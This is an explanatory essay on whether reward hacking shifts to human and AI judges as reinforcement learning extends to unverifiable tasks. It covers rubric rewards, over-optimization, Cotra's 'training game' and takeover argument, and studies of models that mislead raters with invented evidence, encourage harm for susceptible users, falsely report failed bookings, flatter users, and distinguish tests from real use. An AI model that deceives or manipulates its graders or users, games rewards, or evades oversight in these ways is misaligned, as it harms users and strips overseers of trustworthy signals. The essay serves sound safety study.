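# Whether reward hacking will move to human and AI judges as reinforcement learning extends to tasks that cannot be checked automatically

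## The 2022 forecast and the graders used in training today

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an AI system a high reward during training in a way its designers did not want. For a large language model, the reward comes from a grader, which may be a program, a person or another language model. No grader measures exactly what the designers care about, so a model can often raise its score without doing the task better. Training then makes whatever behaviour raised the score more frequent.

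In July 2022, Ajeya Cotra forecast in *Without specific countermeasures* that models trained on human feedback would learn to manipulate the people who graded them. In the reward hacking that drew most attention in 2025, models passed automated tests on programming tasks without solving the tasks, and there was no rater to manipulate. Developers now also train models on unverifiable tasks, whose results no program can check, such as giving medical advice or writing a research report. The reward for these tasks has to come from people or from language models that stand in for them. This brings back much of the situation Cotra described, except that the rater may be a language model.

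### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model first learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it by trial and error. The model in training, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes several responses. It picks each word partly at random, so the responses differ. A grader gives each response a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. Developers repeat this for hundreds or thousands of steps and save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, along the way.

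Many experiments with language-model graders use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares responses to the same prompt with each other. The policy writes a group of responses, the grader scores them all, and the algorithm computes for each response

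$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread. The result $A_i$ is the response's advantage. A response with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. Two brakes keep the policy from lurching: a limit on how much a single update can change the probability of a response, and a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of the model. To train its reasoning model R1, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, DeepSeek took 32 questions at each step and sampled 16 responses to each.

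The algorithm uses only differences in reward within a group of responses. If all the responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *RePO* (2025) tries to fix this limitation. The algorithm also trains only on responses the policy has produced, so it cannot reinforce an exploit that the policy never produces. Because the reward is its only measure of a response's quality, it reinforces a response that was rewarded by mistake as strongly as one that deserved the same reward.

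### Programs, people, reward models and judges

An automated verifier is a program that checks a result. For a maths problem with a known answer, it compares the model's final answer with the right one. For a programming problem, it compiles the code and runs it against test cases. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a first version of its R1 model, using only rewards from such programs in maths, coding and logic and a reward for following the required response format.

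Human raters can grade anything they can read, but they are slow and cost money. The R1-Zero run lasted 10,400 steps with 512 responses in each, or more than five million in total. Paying people to read that many for one training run is hardly practical. Developers who want human judgement in the reward therefore usually ask raters to compare a much smaller number of response pairs, then train a reward model on their choices.

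A reward model is a neural network that learns from such comparisons to give a new response a score. The policy is then trained against that score, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model can also make the comparisons. For R1's helpfulness training, DeepSeek had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 choose between responses. It queried DeepSeek-V3 four times about each pair, shuffling the order of the responses, and kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the final set of 66,000 pairs. These precautions guard against two familiar biases, favoring responses in a certain position and favoring longer ones.

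A judge is a language model that grades responses according to written instructions. It may pick the better of two responses, give a single response a mark out of ten, or check a response against a reference answer. Papers on the subject often call such a model a verifier, which makes it easy to confuse with a test suite. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* reports that judges tend to favour long responses, responses in a particular position and their own writing, and that they struggle to grade answers to problems they could not have solved themselves. Judges are popular because they are cheap and agree with human raters fairly often.

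Many developers now give the judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace the idea to constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which one fixed list of principles guides a model's feedback on every prompt. A rubric is narrower and more concrete than such a list. In HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. In training, a language model more often writes the rubric. Wolfe describes a typical recipe in which the model receives a prompt and an expert's reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 self-contained criteria. Each criterion has either a numerical weight or a label, such as "essential" or "pitfall", that stands for a weight. By August 2026, Shan and Shao could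 list rubric methods for software agents, images and audio.

Rubrics are attractive because they split a vague question, such as whether a response is good medical advice, into smaller ones that a judge can answer. If a rubric has only one criterion and a program can check it, the method is the same as training on an automated verifier. The boundary between checkable and uncheckable tasks is therefore less sharp than it looks, and grading with a rubric falls somewhere between the two.

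### From criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$. A positive weight marks something the response should do, and a negative weight marks a fault it should avoid. Let $g_k$ equal 1 if the judge finds that criterion $k$ holds for the response, and 0 if not. The reward is then

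$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The formula adds the weights of the good things a response does and the faults it avoids, then divides the total to give a score between 0 and 1. When all the weights are positive, the score is the weighted share of criteria met, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026).

Take an invented case. A user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take alongside tablets for high blood pressure. The rubric has four criteria. The response should warn that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure (weight 5). It should explain both that ibuprofen can weaken some of those tablets and that the combination can strain the kidneys (weight 3). It should advise a talk with a doctor or pharmacist (weight 2). It should not tell the user to stop taking the tablets (weight −4). Suppose a response gives the warning and the advice, avoids the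 fault, and mentions the kidneys but says nothing about weakened tablets. A careful judge rejects the second criterion, since half of it is missing, and the reward is

$$\frac{5 + 2 + 4}{5 + 3 + 2 + 4} = \frac{11}{14} \approx 0.79$$

A careless judge notices the word "kidneys" and credits the criterion. The reward rises to 14/14, or 1.0, for exactly the same text. (An empty response would get 4/14, or 0.29, merely for committing no fault.)

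In GRPO, the advantage that results from this mistake doesn't depend on how many points the mistake added. Suppose a group has 16 equally incomplete responses, and the judge credits the second criterion for only one. That response scores 1.0 and the other fifteen score 0.79. Its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, about 3.9, and each of the others gets about −0.26. If the wrongly credited criterion had been worth only a hundredth of a point, the advantages would have been the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the judge errs at random, the mistakes push the policy in different directions and largely cancel over many prompts. But if it errs whenever a response mentions the right organ in passing, their effects add up, and the policy learns to mention organs in passing.

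*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on grader errors, concludes that rubric judges fail mostly by accepting work they should reject. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested one inexpensive judge on science questions, 19.8% of all its decisions were wrong acceptances and 4.4% were wrong rejections. Wrong acceptances are the worse error in reinforcement learning because they reward bad work rather than just withholding reward from good work, and the policy has many chances to discover which bad work gets rewarded.

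Even a perfect judge would leave room for reward hacking, because the rubric itself can be incomplete. The ibuprofen rubric does not penalise an invented statistic or a wrong dose, so a response could meet all four criteria, add a dangerous falsehood and still score 1.0. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish between reward hacking that occurs because the judge misapplies a criterion and reward hacking that occurs because the rubric leaves something out, and a stronger judge can help only with the first.

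### Over-optimization

Researchers measured the gap between score and quality before rubrics came into use. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), all at OpenAI, studied how far a policy can be trained against a reward model before the results get worse. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and defined its scores as the true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, a tenth of which were used for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels, and then trained policies against those smaller models.

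The training score, that is, the score from the grader used in training, kept rising. The score that the gold model gave the same responses rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues call the decline over-optimization. They fitted a curve to it, using as the horizontal axis a distance $d$ between the policy and its starting point (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

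$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves early on, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Quality peaks where the slope is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. More labelled comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models barely beat chance. A larger policy did not worsen overoptimization, as one with 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same distance as one with 1.2 billion.

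The fall probably happens because the policy starts producing responses unlike any that the reward model was trained on. If the longer answer was always the better one in the labelled pairs, the reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores well after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where over-optimized policies wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

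Later work has refined this picture. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of $K$ from the starting policy, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$. Moving the policy further than the data justify brings no gain and risks the decline. Extra data helps little because the gain depends on the logarithm of $M$. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million doubles $\log M$ and raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The rise and fall is also not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a grader that overrates every response by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. The harm depends on whether the grader's errors correlate with something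 the policy can do more of.

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that could actively manipulate a grader, which theirs were too weak to do. They also acknowledged that their set-up excluded rater error, because the gold model was right by definition. Real raters do make mistakes. In a 2017 example the paper cites, a robotic hand training on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Cotra had written about both manipulation by models and errors by human raters three months earlier.

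### Cotra's argument

Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the argument through a story about an imagined company, Magma, and the model it trains, Alex. Alex first learns to predict text and video and to imitate people working on a computer. Magma then trains it with reinforcement learning on tasks ranging from maths puzzles and strategy games to software, business advice and questions from the public. People judge the results, sometimes deferring to an automatic measure such as a game score. Cotra called this approach "human feedback on diverse tasks".

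Cotra's conclusion that the easiest path leads to an AI takeover depends on three stated assumptions. The first is that companies race to build the most powerful models they can. The second is that scaling up this kind of training is enough to produce models that advance science on their own. The third is that companies make only a naive safety effort, correcting the bad behaviour they can see and taking just the most basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra considered the second assumption plausible. She adopted the other two to see clearly what would happen without special care, and said she was not asserting them.

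Cotra then argues that a system able to do research will understand its own circumstances. It will know that it is a machine-learning model, that people score its work, and what those people know, like and fail to notice. Cotra compares it to a student of English who is well aware of how a professor's politics affect the marks.

Suppose the human graders make systematic errors, meaning recurring errors that anyone who understood the graders could predict. In those cases, the response that earns the most reward differs from the one the graders would want if they knew better, and training pushes the model towards the rewarded response. A model that understands this does best by making its behaviour look as good as possible to the graders, while knowingly disregarding their intent whenever that earns more reward. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game".

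She expected the model to behave during training in ways mostly familiar from human life. Where graders hold a false belief, the model would tell them what they believe. In her example, a model trained by the Catholic Church of the 1400s works out that the Earth goes round the Sun but tells the Church the opposite. The model would also flatter its graders by appearing more hard-working, more considerate or closer to their political views than it was. It would put effort into qualities that graders see and skimp on those they do not. One of her examples is a supply chain that runs more efficiently from day to day but is more likely to fail in a rare shortage.

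Cotra considers several ways to improve grading in *Appendices*, a supplement to her essay on the blog Cold Takes. One is to have well-informed people grade how the model treats poorly informed people, so that the model is penalized for telling flat-earthers what they want to hear. She grants that this would stop some deception, but there will always be a best-informed group of graders, and the model can behave as if they were always the ones grading. Another proposal is to require the model to prove its claims. She concedes that this would work well in mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations are decisive and easy to check. In economics, policy or much of biology, graders have to weigh softer arguments, and the most persuasive argument is not reliably the correct one. A wide variety of raters would cancel out some individual biases and make the model less sure who was grading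 it, but flattery works on nearly everyone. Each remedy changes which kinds of manipulation are rewarded, but some manipulation is still rewarded. Even if training had no exploitable errors, honesty would only score as well as playing the training game.

The weakest step in this argument is the one from a reward being available to training finding it. By "incentivized", Cotra means only that the behaviour would earn more reward, and she treats whether training arrives at it as a separate question. Under GRPO, a deception has to appear among the sampled responses before training can reinforce it. Some of the people Cotra spoke to thought honesty was a simpler or more natural strategy, which training might settle on and never leave. She replied that this was a bet on the optimization failing in exactly the way that suits us. As evidence, she asked for repeated, successful predictions that a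 model would not develop a capability its rewards favoured. In 2022 such experiments could provide little evidence either way, because models then lacked the understanding to play the training game.

She expected developers to mix human judgement with automated rewards. She reported that many researchers already considered fully automated rewards risky and were optimistic about human feedback. She agreed that human feedback was the better of the two, but still thought its default version was highly dangerous. She also thought that if other models almost as capable as Alex existed, they might supervise it better than people could, though she saw no straightforward way to make that work.

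She worried that flattery in the lab might be a symptom of a model having learned to pursue reward against its graders' wishes. Such a model could carry the same strategy into a setting where people no longer have tight control, and there the most rewarding strategy might be to take control of the reward. She did not regard the flattery itself as the disaster, because employees, advertisers and politicians shade the truth for their audiences all the time, and a model that did no more would be a nuisance and not a threat to humanity's survival. Evidence that models manipulate today's graders therefore bears on the first half of her argument but does little to strengthen or weaken the second half, about takeover.

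The argument applies to judges with little change, as long as their errors are systematic, and the biases Wolfe lists are systematic by definition. A single judge may in one respect be easier to exploit than a crowd of human raters, because it applies the same instructions to millions of responses and is likely to repeat its mistakes much more consistently. Human raters disagree with each other, so a trick that works on one can fail on the next.

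### Why hacking first drew notice under automated tests

Most of the early large-scale reinforcement learning of reasoning models used automated verifiers, partly because developers already knew that learned graders could be exploited. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in long runs. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage, having found that more steps could lead to hacking. R1-Zero trained against programs for 10,400 steps. The heaviest optimization was therefore against tests, which are harder to fool than a reward model but far from perfect, because a test suite checks a finite number of cases and code can pass them without solving the general problem. Such a cheat is easy to recognise once someone reads the code, whereas a slightly more flattering answer contains nothing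 a reader would recognise as cheating. Cotra had listed technical tampering, such as editing the records that graders see, but thought it more speculative than playing on human biases. The order in which the incidents came to light does not refute her forecast, since it depends on where developers applied the most optimization pressure and where they could see the result.

### Three questions to put to the evidence

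Over-optimization, in the sense of Gao and colleagues, occurs when the training score rises without a matching rise in quality. It does not require deliberate deception by the model. The usual test compares the training score with a reference score from a stronger grader that is not used in training. *Rubric Dropout*, for instance, has a stronger judge from a different model family grade the policy every 20 steps, and Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three leading models. A widening gap between the scores is good evidence of hacking, but a narrow gap is weaker evidence of its absence because the reference grader can miss the same errors as the training grader. The panel of Mahmoud and colleagues agrees with human experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. That is a respectable level of agreement, but a policy could still produce wrong answers that both the panel and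 the experts accept.

Cotra's forecast concerns a model that misleads its graders about what is true or about what it has done. This is more serious than exploiting surface patterns, such as padding answers with headings and extra caveats, which may earn undeserved credit without asserting anything false. Reporting work that never took place, or citing sources that do not support the claim, comes much closer to what she describes. A false statement counts as deception in her sense only if the model had the means to know it was false, so an ordinary mistake that happened to earn a reward does not qualify.

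Reinforcement alone can teach a model to flatter out of habit, without the model representing whoever it is flattering. Some researchers hold that reward generally works this way, shaping what a model does without becoming what it pursues. Playing the training game requires reward-seeking, in which the model chooses its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards. The text of a single response will rarely show whether it came from habit or reward-seeking, but an experiment can distinguish them by holding the task fixed and changing only what the model believes about who or what will grade it. A strategy aimed at the grader should shift with that belief, whereas a habit should persist.

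## Models trained on the approval of human raters and users

To tell whether training on people's approval has made a model's answers better or only more convincing, researchers need to compare people's judgments with known right answers. When people approve of wrong answers, the model may have learned a habit that people reward, such as a confident tone or a well-placed statistic, or it may be knowingly misleading its readers, as Cotra forecast.

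### Convincing wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this comparison on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, the model answered questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset, which have 34 tests each on average. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters.

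Wen and colleagues used stand-ins for human graders during training. For QuALITY, they trained two reward models and ran the experiment once with each. One learned from people who had judged answers and arguments on the same task without a time limit. The other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses and pick the better one. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot, their raters checked a program by writing 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the set. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

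Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers to grade the answers, giving them three minutes for each question and access to the passage. Ten students who knew Python graded the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The graders earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

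| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

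Accuracy barely improved in any of the three runs. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, the raters did worse than if they had chosen between the two answers at random. Lack of effort does not explain this, because the raters used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after training, and on programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it.

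The raters' written comments help explain what changed. The QuALITY model invented evidence even before reinforcement learning, but that evidence was often irrelevant, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was plausible. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and the rater cited them as the reason for agreeing.

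Training changed incorrect programs in a similar way. Before training, they usually failed the first test a rater wrote, but afterwards some passed all three to five of the rater's tests. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up on reading them and relied on tests. They also contained fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. For one problem, the rater accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests, but rejected the original model's program, which passed 58.3%.

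Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose, and false approvals increased much less than they had with the stand-in rewards. The larger increase therefore came mainly from the choice of reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### Missing passages and short time limits

A 5,000-token passage takes most people about 15 minutes to read, so the QuALITY raters had to rely on the model's argument and whatever quotations they had time to look up. The false-approval rates are a poor guide to careful review, since a patient expert would have caught more errors. They are still a fair guide to much ordinary feedback, because crowdsourced ratings often come from anonymous users who spend about a minute on each, as Wen and colleagues point out.

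The training set-up is a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the published code and found that it cut each QuALITY story to its first 482 tokens before giving it to the policy. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two answers and the argument. The policy therefore usually lacked the information to work out the right answer, and the reward models could not have rewarded it for being right, so training could improve only the argument. In the reruns, the policy ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

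Chandna and colleagues then fixed and repeated the run that used the Chatbot Arena reward model. They switched to a newer model that could handle long texts, had it reason before answering, and gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original run. When they restored the truncation and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the training score rose. The original decline therefore seems to have depended partly on the older model or the lack of a reasoning step, but they did not test which.

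Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out by design, because real raters can't check long texts either. This is a reasonable defence of withholding the text from the reward model, since the aim is to study graders that can't verify what they read. It is a weaker defence of withholding it from the policy, because few developers would knowingly train a model to answer questions about a text it couldn't see.

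In their critique, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, or rerun the task-specific reward model or the programming task with fixes. They found milder faults in the programming task. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a 384-token output limit may have favoured the dense code that raters found hard to read. The programming run is also only indirect evidence about human approval, because its training reward came from a weak automated verifier. It suggests that a model trained to pass two easy tests will also convince people that its code is correct if they check it with a few easy tests.

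All of this can happen without the model understanding its raters. The policy had no information about them, and their verdicts were not part of its reward. On most QuALITY questions it had no way to know that its answer was wrong, so arguing confidently for it was closer to bluffing than to lying. The invented quotations are harder to excuse, but the model also invented quotations before reinforcement learning, and training favoured the ones that scored well.

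Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong answers with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. On the new models, the probe did little better than guessing. These models may not have represented their wrong answers as wrong, or they may have done so in a way the probe did not detect.

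### Users who reveal their weaknesses

A model usually knows nothing about the hired rater who will grade it, so it can profit only from tricks that work on raters in general. A user who gives feedback has just been talking to the model, and what the user wrote may show how to win that person's approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what training does with this information. (Carroll is also one of the critics of Wen and colleagues.)

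The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models simulated the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest checkpoint and trained it on the ones with especially good or bad feedback. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from single responses marked good or bad and doesn't need comparisons between responses.

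The experiment used four kinds of conversation. In the first, a user confided a temptation, such as taking drugs, and wanted encouragement. In the second, a user asked for a booking, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user could not see. In the third, a user who was wavering over something harmful asked for advice. In the fourth, a user asked a political question that revealed their own opinion. At first every simulated user rewarded the harmful response. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging drug use, violence and theft, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of harmful choices and endorsing extreme political views.

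A model can be expected to learn what every user rewards, so the more important experiment made only a small share of the users in the therapy-like conversations susceptible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the users' backgrounds, which hinted that the susceptible ones were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Only the susceptible users approved of harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to give them that encouragement while giving everyone else sound advice.

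So few users are enough because their messages differ from those of other users, which lets the model respond to them differently. Good advice earns approval from most users, and encouragement earns more from the rest, so a policy that treats the two groups differently scores higher than any policy that treats them alike. If the model gave everyone the same advice, approval from the 98% would outweigh approval from the 2%, and training would keep the advice sound. The effect persisted when the backgrounds did not call the susceptible users gullible, so the cue need not be an explicit description of weakness.

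Such a model is hard to catch with general tests. When 2% of users were susceptible, it scored no differently from the original model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and toxic language. Few of the prompts in those benchmarks resembled the conversations in which it misbehaved.

Williams and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. They tried giving the judge a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and in another variant they trained the policy to avoid the rejected conversations. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New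 York in such weather. The judge did not remove these conversations, and the tactic still let the model avoid admitting an error.

In the therapy-like and political conversations, the judge detected most of the harmful examples. The policy still became harmful, because it generalised from the borderline conversations that got through. Mixing in ordinary safety data worked no better. Even when such data made up three quarters of the training set, the policy remained harmful in the therapy-like conversations. Its benchmark scores improved, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the problem was fixed.

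The targeting may not involve deliberate assessment of users, since a learned association between certain cues and certain advice would produce the same behaviour. To investigate further, Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, which it had not done in training. With susceptible users, it nearly always argued that the harmful advice was good for them. It sometimes proposed manipulating them for their own benefit, and it rarely stated a harmful motive. Such justifications would serve little purpose if the model were simply calculating how to get a thumbs-up. The researchers speculate that it had internalised the excuses it gave to users. They also caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

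The false booking reports come closest to what Cotra described. The model reported that the booking had succeeded even though the error message was in its context, so it had the information needed to detect that the report was false. But approval of false reports could have trained the model to make them even if it had no representation of what the user believed.

The researchers saw all of this with simulated users they had instructed to reward bad behaviour, and they concede that their advice scenario was unrealistic. They argue that the results are still relevant because a model can learn the behaviour even if only a small minority of users reward it. The argument is persuasive about incentives, but it is less clear that a model trained on real feedback would find such a minority, since real users rarely leave feedback.

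### Hearts and farewells

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training models on feedback from users of Meta's chatbot, who could mark a message with a heart and did so for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the hearts, then used it alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety to train versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They gave the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and tried each version on at least a million user prompts.

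The middle version received 9.7% more hearts than the one trained without the heart reward, and the most heavily weighted version received 28% more. Because hearts are rare, the larger increase is roughly three more hearts per ten thousand messages. Average scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% for the middle version and 16% for the most heavily weighted one. Responses became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks.

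The most heavily weighted version also said goodbye more often. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. This is a clear case of a learned pattern, because the model reproduced something that had accompanied approval in the data, whether or not it had caused the approval. The farewell deceives nobody and does not depend on who is reading.

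### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A far larger case followed at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

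OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. The GPT‑4o update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

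The update had passed most of its checks. It scored well on OpenAI's own test sets, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. That result was weak reassurance, because OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage, which reflect much the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to win.

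Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against good metrics. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The company promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is based on impressions rather than measurements. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and offer some updates to volunteers first. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. Long-term satisfaction is a better signal than a count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it is still a form of approval, so training on it may still reward flattery if users continue to enjoy it.

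OpenAI made its diagnosis after the fact and did not publish a comparison of the model trained with and without user ratings, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed to the problem. A general tendency to agree with users would explain everything OpenAI reported. The two posts contain no evidence that the model formed a view of particular users and chose falsehoods to suit them.

### Flattery in later models

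The incident made it plausible that people reward flattery, and later experiments tested this directly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The October 2025 preprint used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members judge each other's disputes, all from writers the community had decided were in the wrong. On average, 51% of the models' responses said the writer was not in the wrong.

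Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, randomly assigning them to a flattering or a non-flattering version. Those who got the flattering version were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Because the assignment was random, the flattery itself must have raised the ratings. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would be rewarding flattery, although the experiment can't show that the 11 models became flattering this way.

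Newer models differ widely in how often they agree with users when they should not. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit such agreement. They counted a response as inappropriate agreement if it endorsed, or failed to challenge, a claim that called for correction. Among 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, the rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Developers can evidently train a model that seldom agrees inappropriately, at least on messages like these.

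Reducing sycophancy carries some risk of overcorrecting. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more responses that are needlessly discouraging or moralising. It also reports that the model can largely tell tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Low rates of sycophancy in tests therefore deserve a little caution.

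*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far a model's agreement shifts when a prompt's wording leans towards one answer and then towards the opposite one. In the six models tested, the shift grew as the wording committed more strongly to an answer. Telling a model not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having it consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought the shift close to zero, and the model still responded to real evidence.

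Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether models adapt their agreement to the person. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages whose writers seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% when the writers seemed open to it. So the models respond to who is asking, as the policy of Williams and colleagues did, rather than agreeing with everyone equally. But people also speak more gently to those who are easily offended, without intending to deceive them.

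### How much of the flattery comes from raters

The human comparisons that developers train on show some preference for agreement, but its size varies. For three public collections, Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated how often raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a collection from Anthropic's crowdworkers, and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

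When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points and Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured it by 3.4, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This is evidence that whether human feedback teaches flattery depends a good deal on who gives it and what they think they are judging. Chatbot Arena voters are ordinary users choosing the response they like, which is also roughly what a thumbs-up records.

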